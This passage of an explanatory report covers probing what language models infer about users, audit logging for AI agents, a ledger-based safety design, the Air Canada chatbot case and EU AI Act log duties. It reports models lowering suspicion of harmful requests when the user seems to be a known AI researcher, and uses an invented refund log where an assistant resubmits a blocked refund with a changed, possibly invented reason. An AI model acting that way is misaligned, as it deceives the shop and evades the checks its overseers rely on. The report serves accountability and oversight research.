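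Neplenbroek and colleagues used the dashboard's steering method and found that it worked better for restoring a fact than for removing one. When a user had stated a gender or race and stereotypes pulled the other way, steering towards the stated group worked well. But when the user had stated neither, steering towards "no information" often made the models mention the stereotyped group more, though a user might expect it to make the chatbot neutral. Steering too hard also ruined the text, until the reply was only the group's name.

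Even a perfectly selective edit could do harm. Yan and colleagues point out that a model that no longer responds to signs that the user is a child may stop choosing films suitable for children.

### From categories to descriptions

A probe can only choose among the categories it was trained on. *LatentQA*, the method behind Choi's decoder, avoids this limit by training a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) develops the idea into a general-purpose tool that takes activations and a question in ordinary language.

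These tools can give fluent but false answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that they "still hallucinate frequently", although supplying more activations generally helps. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines blind spots for particular concepts, where an oracle fails to report something that the activations contain. An oracle can also guess a plausible answer from the question itself, for example when asked whether the model represents the user as Russian.

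Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove the question. At Anthropic, they trained one model to describe an activation $h$ in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. They measured success by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

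where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions of its activations referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the obvious cue. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They later found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. A dashboard with fields for only age, gender, education and income would not have shown that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker.

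But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions contain false claims at a substantial rate. One falsely described a text about Korean history as naming a particular source. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several points in the text were more often true. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they couldn't do this for claims about the model's estimate of a user, so they looked for support from other methods.

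Editing a description is also an unreliable way to control the model. In one test, Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The steering worked about half the time.

### What users can see today

No widely used assistant is publicly known to show people what its activations encode about them. The memory pages of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude display written notes rather than activations. According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, anyone can explore descriptions of several open models' activations on a public website, but this is a research tool. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

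Outsiders can't build a dashboard for a closed model because they have no access to its activations. The company that runs the model could build one, but it would have to decide how to present an estimate that may misstate what the model represents as well as who the user is. In neutral conversations, Neplenbroek's age probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child", so a dashboard might list an adult who had asked only about bread and water as under 11.

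### The same fixed categories as an ontology

Designing a set of probes is much like writing an ontology, because both require deciding beforehand which attributes of a user to include and which values each can take. Holmov and colleagues chose 13 attributes, including continent (six values), income (three levels) and intent (two kinds). Their method learned the model's estimates from ordinary conversations without human labels, but only for those 13 attributes.

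An ontology limits the conversation state itself, while a dashboard's probes limit only how much of the state the user can see. OntoVPA's rules can't use a user's income to choose a reply unless a developer adds a property for it to the ontology. A neural network may estimate income and act on the estimate even if the dashboard has no probe for it, in which case the user won't see the estimate.

Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *user awareness in frontier models* that when the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher, models including Claude Sonnet 5 could become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests and report less confidence about their own behaviour. The effects varied between models and individuals. Some programs give the model the user's email address, and models can recognise some authors by their writing style. A dashboard could display the user's age, gender,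 education and income correctly and still omit the apparent identity that had changed the reply.

When a user corrects a city in OntoVPA, the correction stays in the record. A network computes new activations for every reply, so a dashboard has to reapply the user's correction each time. The software must therefore store the correction outside the network, as an explicit fact such as "gender: female".

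## Audit records: what can be reconstructed after a conversation

A network's activations are normally gone soon after it replies, so anyone investigating a complaint weeks later has to rely on what the system saved. Nian and colleagues call this work auditing and distinguish it from auditability, which is a property of the system. A company with excellent auditors can still fail to hold anyone accountable if its assistant saved too little.

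### One refund and its log

Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant for a refund on a €240 coat. The return period has ended, so the shop will pay only if the coat is faulty, and an employee must approve any refund above €200 before the payment. An invented log of the conversation might look like this:

```
1  14:02:10  assistant        refund €240, "changed mind"   blocked
2  14:02:31  assistant        refund €240, "faulty"         needs approval
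3  14:05:02  employee 18      approves step 2
4  14:05:03  payment service  pays €240 to customer's card
```

In Nian and colleagues' framework, each of the five questions an auditor must answer requires a different quality in the log.

The first is action recoverability. If line 4 read only "payment service called", the log would include the payment, but the auditor couldn't tell how much the shop had paid or to whom. Nian and colleagues therefore measure the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary details that are kept for each action.

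Lifecycle coverage concerns context such as refusals, retries and approvals. With line 1, the auditor can see that the reason changed 21 seconds after a refusal, and will want to know whether the customer mentioned a fault or the assistant made one up. Without that line, the log would show an ordinary refund for a faulty coat, and the gap would be hard to notice because a log that omits a blocked attempt looks the same as one from a conversation that had none.

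Policy checkability means that the log can settle whether the system complied, which the introduction's restaurant log could not do without a field for the user's agreement. Let $F_\pi$ be the details that a policy $\pi$ requires, $S_\pi$ the steps that could supply them, and $\hat F(s_i)$ the details the log $L$ contains about step $s_i$. Then

$$\exists f \in F_\pi\ \ \forall s_i \in S_\pi:\ f \notin \hat F(s_i) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi(L) = \bot$$

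where $\bot$ means undecidable. The approval rule requires the amount, the approval and the order of approval and payment. If the shop kept approvals in a separate file without times, nobody could establish from the records whether employee 18 had approved the refund before the money left.

The framework covers only rules that software can check against such details. The rule that the coat must be faulty is harder to check because the log contains the word "faulty" but no evidence of the coat's condition.

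Assigning responsibility for an action requires knowing the whole chain of people and programs behind it. The log records that the assistant submitted the new reason, but not whether that reason came from the customer, another agent that classifies returns, or the assistant's own model.

Evidence integrity is protection against later changes. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels: no protection, a log that only accepts additions, a log whose entries are linked by hashes, and a signed log. A hash is a short code computed from data, and in a linked log each one also depends on the one before:

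$$h_i = H(e_i,\ h_{i-1})$$

If someone deleted line 1, the later hashes would no longer match. A shop that controls the entire log could recompute all the hashes, so an outside auditor needs a signature or an earlier hash that the shop can't replace. Even then, the auditor can't tell from the hashes whether the recorded word "faulty" was true.

### Before, during and after the conversation

Nian and colleagues classify auditability tools by when they act. Before release, for example, a program can scan an agent's code and might find that a refund tool writes no log. One such scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 64 percent of them about tools that accept unchecked input from a language model. These findings are only indirect evidence about auditing, because a project could fix all of them and still keep a useless log.

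Code that blocks forbidden actions during a conversation can also record each decision. Aegis, a program that sits between a model and its tools, blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. It wrote signed, hash-linked records and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, so speed is not a good reason to go without them. But it records the immediate caller more reliably than the chain of agents behind it.

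After a conversation, an auditor can try to recover missing information. One method hides a statistical signal in each agent's wording, so that someone with the key can later work out which agent wrote which passage. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, this method attributed passages correctly only 22 to 24 percent of the time. Other methods did worse, but even this accuracy is too low to justify assigning blame. No such method can recover an approval that the system never recorded.

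The same group developed the framework and all three tools, but it has not yet used the tools together to audit one working system from start to finish.

### Agentic Redux: a ledger with a proof

In Agentic Redux, the ledger is part of the design from the start. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a process in which a human expert first writes an ontology of the field. A language model then derives the agents' roles, the part of the state each role may see, and the invariants, which are rules the system must never break. The model also turns all of this into code.

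The agents, which can use language models, cannot change the shared state themselves. They propose actions to a "meta-agent", which despite its name is ordinary code working through a checklist. For a proposed action $a$ at time $t$, it computes the state that would result,

$$\hat s = \text{apply}(s, a, t)$$

and tests every invariant on $\hat s$ in order, stopping at the first that fails. If all pass, $\hat s$ becomes the new state. Otherwise the state stays as it was, and the code either rejects the proposal or refers it to a person. In each case it adds one entry to the ledger with the time, the action, the outcome and any invariant that failed.

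In Sterling's simplest example, one agent proposes spending $45,000 and another $60,000 from a budget of $100,000. Each proposal fits the budget, but together they exceed it, and two agents acting independently might not detect this. The meta-agent approves whichever proposal comes first and rejects the other.

The main theorem states that the system never reaches a state that breaks an invariant. The argument is an induction. With $I$ for the set of invariants,

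$$s_0 \models I \quad\text{and}\quad \forall i:\ \big(s_{i+1} = s_i \ \text{ or }\ s_{i+1} \models I\big) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \forall n:\ s_n \models I$$

If the system starts in a permitted state, and every step either changes nothing or leads to a state that has passed all the tests, it stays in permitted states. The proof does not depend on the quality of the proposals, so it holds even if an agent hallucinates or an attacker controls the agent. A second theorem is that every decision adds exactly one entry to the ledger and no step alters an old one. A language model directed by Sterling wrote about 90 percent of the appendix containing the full proofs, but the central argument is short enough to check by hand.

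The guarantee holds only if the starting state satisfies the invariants, the code can test them on the recorded state alone, the meta-agent handles one proposal at a time, and the actual software behaves like the mathematical model. Sterling warns that real software has bugs and recommends a separate monitoring layer. When the meta-agent refers a case to a person, that person may override an invariant. The ledger records the decision, but the first theorem's guarantee no longer holds for the state.

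The second theorem also covers only what the system itself does. The ledger in the proof has no hashes or signatures, so nobody could tell from it that an administrator had edited the stored file.

### Billing for David's drug tests

Sterling developed the design for drug tests billed to AHCCCS, Arizona's public health insurer. A "presumptive" test detects a type of drug, such as opioids, and a more expensive "definitive" test identifies the substance. AHCCCS covers three definitive tests in 90 days for a patient whose last positive result was more than 90 days ago. For a patient with a positive result in the past 30 days, it covers one definitive test every seven days.

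David, a patient in Sterling's example, is in the 90-day group and has a negative definitive test on March 23. On March 26 a presumptive test detects opioids, and the clinic orders a definitive test the same day to confirm it. The new result moves David into the 30-day group, and the March 23 test has already used up that week's allowance. A billing clerk who still has him in the 90-day group would count the new definitive test as the second of three and wrongly expect the insurer to pay.

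The agents for lab orders, billing and clinical status each have access to only part of the information in David's case. The meta-agent has access to all of it, so it can reject the billing proposal and record the seven-day rule as the reason. How to respond to his relapse is a medical decision, which the system leaves to a person.

Suppose the clinical agent misreads the lab report and proposes recording the opioid test as negative. David stays in the 90-day group, the next definitive test satisfies every invariant, and the ledger correctly records an approval. The theorem still holds, but the insurer rejects the claim. The same could happen if the billing proposal arrived before anyone had entered the positive result.

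The proof cannot show whether a model has read the facts correctly or whether an invariant matches the insurer's regulations. Sterling wanted to tell people "with 100% accuracy" whether the insurer would cover a test, which would require both to be true. The evidence for the design is proofs and working code, and it does not include measurements of how often the design gets real claims right.

### Rules, prompts and explanations

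An auditor who wants to know why an assistant acted as it did may have three quite different kinds of record:

| Record | What an auditor can check | What remains uncertain | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of rules fired | Whether the decision followed from the stored facts | Whether those facts were true | Exact, given the starting facts and the same version of the rules |
| Log of model inputs and outputs | What the user wrote, what else the model received and what it answered | Why the model gave that answer | Exact for the surrounding code, but the model may answer differently |
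| Explanation the model writes afterwards | Whether its claims agree with other records | Whether the stated reason was the real one | None |

Sterling's ledger is close to the first kind. The function that applies an action always gives the same result for the same inputs. An auditor with the starting state and the original code could therefore take the approved actions in order, recompute every later state and check every verdict. (VOnDA's debugger can also keep a log of rules.)

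A developer could not tell from this replay why an agent thought David's test was negative. The ledger entries in Sterling's proof contain the proposed action but not the model's inputs and outputs. The proof represents the models' responses as a separate sequence, and a developer would have to save that sequence along with the lab report.

A log of inputs has to include everything the model received, such as standing instructions, retrieved documents, memory notes and tool results, because the visible chat may contain only a small part of this. The log should also identify the exact version of the model, although the company that runs the model may have withdrawn it by the time of the audit. Even the same version may produce a different answer from the same inputs, because language models usually generate text partly at random.

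Repeating the request can still reveal a recurring problem, such as the assistant replacing "changed mind" with "faulty" in 30 of 100 reruns. The developer can also feed the saved outputs into the rest of the program to test whether a new rule would have stopped the refund.

An explanation written afterwards is weaker evidence. When someone asks the assistant why it approved a refund, it writes a new answer, and nothing ensures that this answer describes what led to the approval. For example, the probes of Neplenbroek and colleagues detected assumptions about users that rarely appeared in the models' answers. An explanation can still help an auditor decide what to check. If the assistant says the customer reported a torn seam, the auditor can search the chat for that report.

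### The airline chatbot

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerns a disputed refund. On November 11, 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But it linked to a page where the airline ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week, but the airline would not refund the difference. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

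Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, and that customers had no reason to check one part against another. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt $812.02, including interest and fees.

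Moffatt's screenshot was the evidence of what the chatbot had said. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Liability depended on whether the airline had taken reasonable care to give accurate information, so how the chatbot worked hardly mattered. A log of its internal steps might have shown what caused the error, but the airline would probably still have been liable.

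Ordinary business records could have mattered more. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff, the contract with its passengers, but that defence failed because it did not submit the relevant part. It also provided no evidence of the reduced fare, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's account of a phone call in which an employee had put the fare at about $380 per flight. The tribunal had no evidence that the employee had discussed whether passengers could apply for the reduced fare after travel. A recording of the call might have helped the airline if the employee had said this was not allowed, because Moffatt could then hardly have claimed to rely on the chatbot when buying the return ticket five days later.

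To prevent a repeat, the airline would need to know where the 90-day rule came from. If the chatbot used scripted replies, a log of rules fired would identify the script to correct. If it used a language model, a log of inputs would show whether the model had been given an outdated document or had generated the rule without a source. A ledger like Sterling's would have caught the error only if someone had written the fare policy as an invariant and the software could detect that the chatbot's sentence contradicted it.

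The written decision is easy to audit because it lists every amount. By its figures, the two tickets cost $1,640.36 and would have cost $969.48 at the reduced fare, a difference of $670.88. The tribunal made two addition errors of $10 each and awarded $650.88 in damages.

### The European duty to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*). Companies that supply these systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and so must organisations that use the systems (European Commission, *Article 26*).

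Whether a chatbot counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists uses such as hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery. An assistant that screened job applicants would be subject to the duty, but an ordinary airline chatbot probably would not.

As of December 2026, the duty does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October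 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

The Act specifies minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. For other systems, it gives no specific guidance on which data to record, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight. The refund log, for example, does not record what employee 18 saw before approving the payment. If the screen showed only "faulty coat, €240", the employee could not have known about the earlier refusal.

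Six months may also be too short. If that minimum had applied to Moffatt's chat, the required retention period would have ended in May 2023, nine months before the decision, although a company that knows about a complaint can keep the relevant log for longer. Keeping every log for years would conflict with users' ability to delete what an assistant remembers about them. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, removing personal details or keeping only hashes of some data, but they have not established how much a company can remove before an audit becomes impossible.
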